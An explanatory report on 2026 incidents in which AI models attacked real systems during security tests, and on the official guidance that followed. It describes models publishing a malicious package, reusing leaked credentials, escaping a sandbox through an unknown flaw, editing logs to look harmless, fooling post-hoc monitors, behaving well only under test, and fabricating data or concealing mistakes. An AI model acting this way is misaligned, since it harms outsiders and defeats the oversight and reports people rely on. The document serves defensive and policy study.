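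Anthropic considers the case involving Mythos 5 the most serious. The exercise included a document showing that one of the fictional company's employees would regularly install a software package that didn't yet exist. Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to get an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, so that it could publish a malicious package under that name. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It published the package, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages in closed environments, but one scanner leaked its credentials and Mythos 5 used them to enter the security company's live database.

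The other three cases went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one with a similar name, downloaded data about its users and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into outside systems. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
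- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

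### Comparing the model's statements with the evidence

To test those statements, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original agent had received, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The original agent had clearly reached that conclusion in three cases, about 1% of its actions. In the rest, it either described the results as part of the simulation or didn't address the question.

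Mythos 5 could evidently recognise evidence of a real system, but the copies had not read the false statement in the instructions that there was no internet access. That statement gave any agent that believed it some reason to interpret what followed as a simulation, so the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias.

Other results are harder to attribute to the false instructions. Anthropic stopped the replay at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the malicious package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had since collected more evidence that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm more often (in 27% of answers compared with 13%) when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that no operator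 would read.

Anthropic also compared the model's words with its internal activity, using tools that translate that activity into text or single words. The results suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

Next, Anthropic changed the evidence during the task. Signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it might be dealing with a real system but did not clearly change its actions. When one line stated that the target was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

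This differs from AISI's finding that 16 clarifications had no effect. Where the text appeared in the model's input may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line was in the newest result, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary that got further from the end of the input as the model worked. Another Anthropic experiment also suggests that position matters. Without a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

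Relying on written rules to restrain an agent is risky for a company because a rule that works in a short test may lose its effect after the agent has worked for hours, even if nobody has tried to get round it.

Biased reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run to detect sabotage or extreme recklessness. They missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real-world stakes. By contrast, Anthropic estimates that Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely.

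### OpenAI's models break out

OpenAI had disclosed its incident on 21 July, before the other two organisations disclosed theirs. According to Anthropic, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In this incident, the models actually escaped their test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's cases, where the test environment already had an internet connection. The incident is also harder to blame on careless testers, because they had isolated the models and the isolation failed through a flaw that nobody had told them about.

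Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google as further evidence that attacks on real targets are not limited to one developer.

### Attacker, misconfiguration or the model's own choice

No outside attacker appears in any of these accounts. The remaining causes are the test's configuration and the model's own choice, and most incidents involved both. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but an open connection doesn't explain why a model used it to attack someone.

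| Incident | How the model reached outsiders | Main cause | Support for that judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Testers allowed internet access | The model's choice, with faulty instructions contributing in some runs | Strong. It also happened with workable instructions, and it continued in replays that described the target as real |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Configuration error | The model's choice, which the error made possible | Fairly strong. Signs of a real system barely changed its actions, but the instructions had misled it |
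| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Configuration error | The error and the lack of stated limits, together with the model's failure to check | Moderate. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that it had no authorisation |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Configuration error | The error and the model's biased reading of the evidence | Mixed. It stopped by itself, but in most replays it carried on |
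| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Configuration error | Unclear | Weak. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| OpenAI, several models | They exploited an unknown flaw | The models' choice | Good for the escape itself, since no error gave them access, but it doesn't establish why they did it |

"Choice" here means only that the model took this action when others, including giving up, were available. In its own cases, Anthropic found no sign that agents had a goal beyond solving the exercise, cooperated with each other or tried to hide what had happened. In AISI's case, by contrast, agents reused each other's accounts and one disguised its earlier activity.

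AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings with each other, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Each also had a stake in the result, because AISI had designed its test and Anthropic had trained the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is reviewing both sets of incidents.

### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also tested whether the behaviour was specific to one exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. A second model simulated the internet and everyone on it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model stopped before doing so, they recorded the main reason given in its written reasoning.

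| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

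GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops when it can't open an email account may continue once it can. The researchers think this could partly explain why some more capable successors attacked more often. Opus 4.8's attack rate may be too low, because it ran out of input space in 153 of 200 runs.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

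Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from its September assessment. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a new test that Anthropic had kept out of training. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning also reduced such reasoning on that test. This second result is better evidence than a comparison of old and new models, because it links the improvement to a particular change. But Anthropic never found a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, so it can't show that it has removed the cause.

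AISI found that Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the more recent Anthropic models did so far more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so AISI can't confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. The newer models might behave worse in ordinary work than they did in the tests.

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting an alignment test. This may distort the results in the opposite direction, since the model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. AISI points out that the attacks were still outside the task the model had been given.

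In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is also cautious about this comparison, because the two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Their 30% rate is far above the 1% or less in AISI's scenarios, but differences between the tests could produce such a gap. Anthropic included an exercise with no permitted solution, and AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code.

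Anthropic offers its explanation as a hypothesis and AISI doesn't reject it, so the two organisations disagree less than their emphasis suggests. More simulations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question if each new model is better at recognising them. Records of real work would help if investigators don't rely on what the model writes about its situation. OpenAI found that its models mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that its environment isn't real.

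## August to December 2026: new official advice and incident reporting

AISI published its incident report on 4 August 2026, and the NCSC responded the same day with a statement from its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. He said models had carried out unsanctioned actions on the open internet and had sometimes shown "human-like deceptive behaviour". UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* also quotes his call for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected. He said relying only on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

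AISI's exercise illustrates his point, because agents had been exceeding the limits of the test for days before its security team noticed.

On 20 August the NCSC followed with practical advice in a blog post, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is interim and formal guidance will eventually replace it. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes the advice as intended for people who design and operate environments for agents, in public bodies and companies of any size.

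### Deciding how much autonomy an agent needs

The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose controls. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the three arrangements the NCSC distinguishes. With a human in the loop, a person approves actions before they happen. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews what the agent does.

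Under the first arrangement, a recruiter would confirm every invitation from the recruitment agent. The second would save her time, but the agent could delete the whole queue before she noticed, so it suits actions that are slow or easy to reverse. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends combining human oversight with software-enforced controls and making named people responsible for what the agent does.

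The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model, because attackers or users may bypass them and they may be too weak for risky work. Turner lists classifiers and "deterministic provers" among the safeguards that could be added. A deterministic prover is presumably a program that uses fixed logical rules to check whether a proposed action is allowed. The NCSC expects monitoring and a plan for incidents whatever protections the model has.

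### Red lines, and what an instruction can achieve

Before deploying an agent, an organisation should write down which activities are inside and outside the agent's scope, including any "red lines". The agent's instructions should specify its goal, the actions it may take and when it must stop and ask a person.

The summer's tests support this advice. In AISI's replays, an explicit prohibition prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks, but information about the real victim had no effect.

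Written limits can also become less effective during a long task. The NCSC notes that an agent may lose important constraints when its software compresses the earlier record, so organisations may need to repeat those constraints. This is consistent with Anthropic's experiments, in which a reminder worked much better when it was the last thing the model had read.

Repetition does not prevent every failure, and the NCSC tells organisations to combine prompts with technical and operational controls. The recruitment company could tell its agent never to delete an unscored application and also set the database to reject such requests. The database would then block the deletion even if the agent disregarded the instruction, unless the agent found a flaw in the database.

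### "Not human" and "human-like"

Turner quotes the NCSC's reminder that an agent is "not human" and lacks "common sense or human traits", so it may interpret its goals in literal or unexpected ways. Sixteen days earlier, Whitehouse had called some models' behaviour human-like.

The two remarks are compatible. Whitehouse was describing what the models did, and fake accounts that vouch for malicious code look like deception whoever creates them. The August advice is about what a designer can safely assume. A manager can leave much unsaid when instructing an employee, who knows that "find the flag" does not include attacking strangers, but she can't count on an agent to infer such limits.

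But literal reading is only part of the problem. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking even under conditions where it identified the harm when asked. Clearer wording would not stop a model from crossing a limit it can already identify, so agents need controls that work even when they interpret their instructions correctly.

### Four levels of network access

Most of those controls concern the agent's surroundings. The NCSC advises running agents in a sandbox. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) says the sandbox's boundary has to cover where the code runs, the agent's network connections, its powers on the computer, the identities available to it and the data it can read. Together these determine the agent's "blast radius", which is how much damage it could do if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over.

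For the network, the NCSC recommends denying all connections by default and allowing only those the task requires. It describes four levels of restriction.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Consequence if it tries to attack an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | The network does nothing to stop it |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It can attack only by way of sites on the list |
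| 3 | Only the service that runs the model | It has no permitted route to outsiders, though data still goes to that service |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | It would have to escape from the sandbox first |

AISI had chosen Level 1 for its exercise so that the models could download tools. For especially risky work, the NCSC now considers it most robust to download the tools and information beforehand and then disconnect the environment. That would have met AISI's stated need for tools, although a disconnected test measures less of what a real attacker could do.

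Heaton argues that Level 2 matters even for an agent that can only read, because it can still leak private data through the web addresses it opens. An approved list of addresses blocks most but not all such leaks, since the EchoLeak attack went through a service on the browser's own list.

Such lists also leave agents open to attacks through sites they need for their work. The attack on the software project went through GitHub, which many programming agents need, so allowing it would leave that route open. Where a list is too coarse, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic and can interpret requests to the service the agent is using. The proxy could let the agent download code but hold a request to open an account until a person approves it. A rule that permits all reading also has gaps, because fetching a page can confirm a request or start a password reset,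 as Heaton points out.

Level 4 has a different drawback. The organisation needs its own copy of the model, and the leading American developers generally don't supply copies of their best models, so most organisations would have to use an open-weight one. The three open-weight models that Google DeepMind's researchers tested were far worse at resisting prompt injection than Gemini 4 Argon. An agent at this level can't send stolen files anywhere, but a hidden line in a CV would be more likely to change its assessment of the applicant.

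### Isolating the machine

The NCSC has a similar scale for the computer the agent runs on. At the lowest level, the agent shares a machine with other work and nothing separates them, so an agent that breaks out of its own program may reach whatever else is on the machine. At the highest level, the agent has dedicated hardware.

Infosecurity Magazine adds that the NCSC wants organisations to keep the place where the agent's commands run, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model separate from one another where possible. If the proxy and the logs are on another machine, an agent that takes control of its own machine cannot simply switch them off.

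The NCSC warns that agents may find configuration mistakes or flaws in these controls and use them to escape. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each one works. In the summer's incidents, Anthropic's partners wrongly believed their environments were closed. A tester would have discovered the mistake by trying to open an outside website from inside. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. No routine check would have found it, so only another layer of isolation could have contained them.

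### Identities and short-lived credentials

Each agent should have its own identity, not shared with any employee or other system, and only the permissions its task requires. If the recruitment agent used a recruiter's account, the logs would record the deleted applications under her name. If the agent had its own account, the company could see which agent was responsible and suspend only that one.

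The NCSC counts every credential an agent can use as part of its blast radius, including API keys (passwords for programs), access a user has granted through another service, and logged-in sessions. It wants these credentials to expire as soon as is practical. A proxy can also add the credential to a request after the request leaves the agent. The agent then never sees the credential and can't be tricked into revealing it, although it can still misuse whatever access the proxy provides.

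This advice is more conventional than the incidents that prompted it, but it may be the most useful part. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If the victims had used short-lived credentials, some of those intrusions would have been harder, whatever the models' aims.

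### Records, attribution and the off switch

The NCSC asks organisations to make sure they can examine an agent's activity in near real time and afterwards. Turner lists the agent's transcripts, access logs, proxy records and network traffic, and says the logs should be immutable where possible.

Keeping several kinds of record matters because the agent writes its own transcript. Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in its transcript, whereas a network log would have recorded connections to the real GitHub. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which is a good reason to store logs where an agent can't change them.

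Someone also has to read the records in time. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours, then extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. An agent that behaves well when observed might pass this trial and misbehave later. The phased introduction that the Five Eyes agencies recommended in May has the same problem.

Another recommendation is that organisations make it easy for third parties to find out who runs an agent, for instance by using internet addresses that anyone can look up and trace to a name, or by adding identifying information to the agent's messages. A developer who receives a suspicious code change from an agent could then contact its operator at once. But an agent that can reach Tor can hide its address, so this measure depends on the network restrictions.

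Finally, an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. The NCSC points out that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly cut its network access and its connection to the model. Otherwise, a program the agent started earlier might keep running, or another copy of the agent might carry on. Even a complete shutdown does not remove what the agent has published, such as the accounts and files that later agents reused in AISI's exercise.

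### What changed after December 2025

In his December 2025 post, David C assumed an attacker, and his central rule was to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. Under that rule, an agent that reads only its company's own documents would keep all its privileges, because their author is trusted. The August advice gives reasons to limit that agent too. Its instructions, its tools or the systems it can reach can cause problems even if no outsider has written anything it reads.

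In December, a series of failed tool calls was a warning sign that an attacker might be refining a prompt injection. After the summer, it could equally mean that an agent was trying to get around an obstacle, as when Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess a password.

The largest difference is who needs protection. The earlier post was mainly about preventing harm to an organisation and its customers through its own AI system. The measures on attribution and shutdown are meant to protect outsiders from attacks that could come from the organisation, even if all its staff are honest.

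Most of the engineering advice stayed the same. Both documents recommend deterministic safeguards, restricted access and detailed logs, and both warn against relying on protections that exist only inside the model. The NCSC could respond quickly because it could extend its existing advice to misbehaving models without deciding why they misbehave. The August measures also limit what a compromised agent can do, so an organisation that adopts them gets some protection against prompt injection.

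Restrictions of this kind can slow defenders, and criminals have no reason to follow them. On 21 September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up, though no rise comparable to the recent surge in software patches had appeared by then.

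In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, which sets out questions it wants researchers to work on. Paul J and Brad A introduce the chapter by saying that the newest models are changing what attackers and defenders can do.

### OpenAI's reports of misalignment

The August advice helps an organisation notice misbehaviour but does not ensure that anyone else will hear about it. Outsiders discovered two of the year's most prominent cases. OpenAI learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly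 disclosed the episode, and it promised rules for such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

It published them on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary and came with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain the procedure:

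1. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it.
2. The case goes on one of three tracks. OpenAI reports it publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, usually complex cases that involve third parties, take longer.
3. OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.
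4. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, and is overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant a case is. It also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, which suggests that the current threshold depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. The slowest track probably contains the cases that outsiders most need to know about, because in those cases a model has affected somebody else.

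The six cases vary widely. The table sets them against the NCSC's August advice.

| What OpenAI's models did | Which of the NCSC's measures could help |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra-family model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore developer messages | Reading transcripts; repeating constraints, unless the model obeys the summary |
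| During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models aimed to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between sources | Reading transcripts |
| A model searched GitHub for exposed API keys, tried disposable email accounts and then fabricated earnings data | Network limits for the search and the accounts; none for the fabrication |
| Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites, without asking the user, to get citations or image-search results | An approved list of destinations |
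| Models in separate training samples exchanged requests and answers through an internal software store | Separate access for each agent; limits on the outside internet would not help |
| Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites despite instructions to use only local files | An approved list of destinations |

The first case resembles an indirect prompt injection in which the model injects instructions into its own input. The NCSC had warned that a summary might lose a constraint, but these summaries added instructions that worked against the developer's. Software that trusts a model's own notes would pass those instructions on to the next stage of the task.

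In the first two cases, nothing needed to leave the test environment, so a firewall would have had nothing to block. The other cases fit ordinary security work better. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because OpenAI lacked sufficient security controls to catch them and because the models' abilities had grown faster than it expected.

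The six-day and 12-day limits can't help with behaviour that nobody has noticed. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about 11 months before publication. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI discovered some of the behaviour months after it happened.

OpenAI's framework covers cases with neither a flawed product nor an attacker, which CVE entries and reports of safeguard bypasses do not. However, it is one company's promise, and OpenAI decides what qualifies.

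### Telling the authorities

Publishing a report is also different from informing a cyber agency. A UK organisation attacked by an AI agent could report the attack to the NCSC like any other cyber incident, but a developer whose model misbehaves without breaking into anything has no equally obvious way to report it.

The EU's AI Act and a California law passed in 2025 require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and California's emergency services office, neither of which is a cyber-defence agency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate procedure for critical safety incidents that includes external reporting. The framework also treats loss of control as a category of risk alongside cyber offence.

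On 12 October, the UK government proposed to bring such incidents into its cyber-security law. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will consider how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime. The aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from threats including loss of control, which the government describes as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight.

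Accounts differ on how firm the plan is. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the bill will have amendments on these risks. The Cabinet Office writes only that the government will "explore" strengthening parts of the bill, and leaves the details to discussions with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply.

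Reporting near misses would also be valuable. The maintainer in AISI's exercise never accepted the malicious code, so a scheme limited to actual damage would have missed the attack. But a duty that applied only to essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, could leave out the organisation with the best information, because the developer would know about the near miss and the service might not.

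Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. She also wants companies to monitor agents as they run, because reports have often come months late. In her example, it took months to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal. Her company sells products for this kind of monitoring, but the delay supports her argument.

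The government has also asked the NCSC and AISI to work out how to respond to a major incident involving agents. The Cabinet Office thinks such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release any system whose risks they can't adequately control. Withholding release would not have prevented most of the year's known cases, in which the models did the damage during training or tests.

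## Which misalignment risks the security approach covers and which it misses

By late 2026 the cyber agencies were giving much the same advice about models that misbehave as about models that an attacker manipulates. How far that advice deals with misalignment depends on the part of the problem. The Alignment Project, through which AISI funds outside research, divides the problem into two questions in AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

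Security controls mainly stop an agent from taking harmful actions. If a recruitment company removes its agent's delete tool, the agent can't delete waiting applications, but the model may still produce text that calls for the deletion. Alignment training is meant to change what the model produces.

The rate of harm is the rate of harmful attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that the controls fail to stop. If a model attempts something harmful in 1% of its tasks and the controls stop 95% of those attempts, harm follows in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of tasks, or one in 2,000. Halving either rate would halve the harm, so a company could reduce whichever is cheaper to reduce.

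But this calculation assumes that the controls fail at random. If a model keeps trying routes until one works, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, its harmful attempts will concentrate on the gaps in the controls, and far more than 5% may succeed. Much of the disagreement about the security approach is about how often models will behave this way.

### The case for relying on security controls

Internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recommends that anyone analysing the threats to an agent treat its model as "maximally malicious". He describes three ways an agent can harm its user. The model or its provider may be malicious, the system may go wrong because of an error or a badly phrased instruction, or an attacker may inject instructions. Nobody can currently rule these out, so he makes that assumption and asks what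 the agent's tools would let it do.

That assumption is useful because a model can act only through its tools. Rescorla sees a harmful tool call as essentially the same problem as an offensive chatbot answer, since both are wrong outputs from the model. He gives the example of a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent tried to delete all her messages. A limit on deletions would have protected her whether the cause was a planted instruction or the model's own mistake.

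The approach also doesn't require a theory of the model's aims. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5 at length and never found a single root cause for its behaviour. A closed network would have kept the model away from strangers' systems from the start, without anyone having to determine whether it believed the strangers were real.

Institutions already exist to apply such controls. Companies employ people to manage accounts, read logs and respond to incidents, and national agencies advise them. A hospital can have its IT staff restrict an agent, but there is nobody it can ask to determine a model's goals.

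*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, an interview by Inside AI Policy with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, reaches a similar conclusion. Schneier thought a better prompt might have prevented the particular deception in AISI's test, but he saw no way to do this universally because so much depends on context that the models don't grasp. His main lesson was that AI companies need much better security.

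Many AI safety researchers also accept these controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading developers. Its ten principles for managing agents include least privilege and interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent while it is working). It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that much of the current harm comes from failing to use the controls rather than from their limits.

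*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) compares alignment to education, which can reduce crime but can't eliminate it. Societies therefore add layers of defence in proportion to the damage someone could do. No country protects its nuclear warheads only by educating the guards, for example. But the comparison also supports work on alignment, because countries vet the guards carefully as well as restricting what they can do.

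A company that consistently treated a model as fully malicious wouldn't let it write to customers or produce software for anyone to run. Rescorla accepts that every new capability makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous. In practice a company has to trust the model to some degree, and how much it should trust the model depends on what the model is likely to attempt.

### The case that they miss the problem

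Misalignment arises largely in training, before most users of a model have any say in it. The NCSC's August advice is for organisations that run agents. These organisations can restrict a model but usually can't retrain it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommended changes to training, but developers are free to ignore that advice.

This objection concerns the guidance's audience more than its controls. A developer can isolate a model during training just as a hospital can isolate an agent in use, and most of the incidents in the summer of 2026 happened at organisations that could have used such isolation.

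Testing is harder to justify as a safeguard. The Singapore Consensus describes behaviour that undermines human control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and gives the example of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A company that relaxes its restrictions after a successful trial may therefore be relying on good behaviour that won't continue after the trial.

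Harm can also come through permitted actions. Suppose the recruitment agent has no delete tool but still has to empty its queue. It could give every remaining application a score of zero without reading it. Scoring is its job, so its permissions would allow this, and the database would record hundreds of valid entries. If the company required a written reason for every score, the agent could write a plausible one for each zero.

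AISI's incident was similar in this respect. Bruce Schneier read the prompt AISI had published and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers foresaw. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) raises a related problem, that individually benign steps can add up to harm. It presents this as a weakness of alignment training, which often focuses on single exchanges, but permission systems that check one step at a time have the same weakness.

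Copies of a model can also fail together, which reliability engineers call common-mode failure. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out that in most institutions an important judgement passes through several people, who can catch each other's mistakes. An AI model combines much of that judgement in one set of weights, so a flaw in its training data or guiding principles reaches everyone who uses it.

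Shared blind spots can greatly weaken safeguards. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, all three will miss the same one 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewers are three copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss it nearly 10% of the time, so the second and third copies add almost nothing. A company assessing its own risk would also have no reason to consider that thousands of others might suffer the same failure in the same week.

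Finally, a sufficiently capable model may find flaws in the controls meant to limit it. OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test environment through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that ordinary safeguards against misuse are not designed to resist a misaligned model that deliberately works against them. Researchers are developing stronger methods, but AISI believes these "don't reliably scale past a certain level of AI capability", because human auditors can no longer keep up. It therefore considers alignment research necessary for future models. AISI doesn't specify that level, so its argument supports working on both controls and alignment now, but doesn't show that today's controls are useless.

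### Five failures and five controls

The two cases are easier to judge by looking at particular failures. In the table, a strong control would normally prevent the harm if set up properly. A partial control prevents some instances or reduces the damage, and a weak control does little.

| Failure | Least privilege | Sandboxing | Monitoring | Human approval | Better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
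| An injected email makes an assistant send out private files | Strong, if the assistant can do without sending email | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| An agent disables updates to keep a server running | Strong, unless managing updates is its job | Weak | Strong | Strong, if the change needs approval | Partial |
| An agent attacks outsiders to finish a task | Partial | Strong, while the boundary holds | Partial | Partial | Partial |
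| A model behaves well only under test | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unknown |
| A developer's internal model misuses its broad access | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |

#### The injected email

Removing the assistant's ability to send email stops this theft, but many companies bought the assistant partly to send email. If the assistant keeps that ability, a sandbox helps little, because the stolen files leave through the company's own mail server, which the assistant has permission to use. Monitoring records the theft after the files have gone, but it is more useful earlier if the attacker needs several attempts and someone notices the failures.

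A person who has to approve each message may catch an odd recipient but miss hidden data. Training can't guarantee that an injection will fail.

#### The disabled updates

An agent that keeps a server running usually doesn't need to change the server's update settings, so the operator can withhold that permission unless managing updates is the agent's job. In that case, a sandbox doesn't stop the agent from damaging the server it is supposed to look after, because the server is inside the sandbox.

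Monitoring works much better here than for the stolen files, because the danger builds up slowly. A routine scan for missing updates would reveal the problem whatever the agent reported, and an administrator could turn updates back on. The scan would be too late only if an intruder had already used one of the unpatched flaws.

Human approval would catch a request to turn updates off, but it might not catch an agent that postponed the restart every night if the company classed postponement as routine. Training can teach a model not to sacrifice security for uptime, but developers can't train it on every bad target a customer might set. The operator could also avoid much of the problem by asking for a server that is both running and fully updated, which would take less work than any of the five controls.

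#### The attack on outsiders

A company can set permissions only on its own systems. An agent that opens an account on a public website, or finds a stranger's leaked password, gains access that the company never gave it and can't withdraw. Least privilege still helps by limiting the tools and credentials the agent starts with.

Sandboxing is the most direct safeguard, because an agent on a machine with no outside connection has no way to reach outsiders. It fails when someone leaves the connection open, when the agent escapes through an unknown flaw, or when the attack goes through a website that the task requires.

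Monitoring would have to work quickly, since AISI's team noticed the attacks only after several days. Anthropic's new monitors missed the malicious package because they relied too much on the model's description of its surroundings. Having a person approve every connection would be impractical during a long task. Requiring approval only for new accounts and uploads is more realistic, though someone who sees a single harmless-looking upload may not recognise that it is part of an attack.

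Training is promising because Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders far less often in AISI's scenarios. It is rated only partial because those models also recognised tests more often.

#### Good conduct only under test

Least privilege and sandboxing reduce the damage if a model's behaviour changes after testing, but they don't help testers predict that change. A sandbox may even make testing less reliable if the model can tell from its artificial surroundings that it is being tested.

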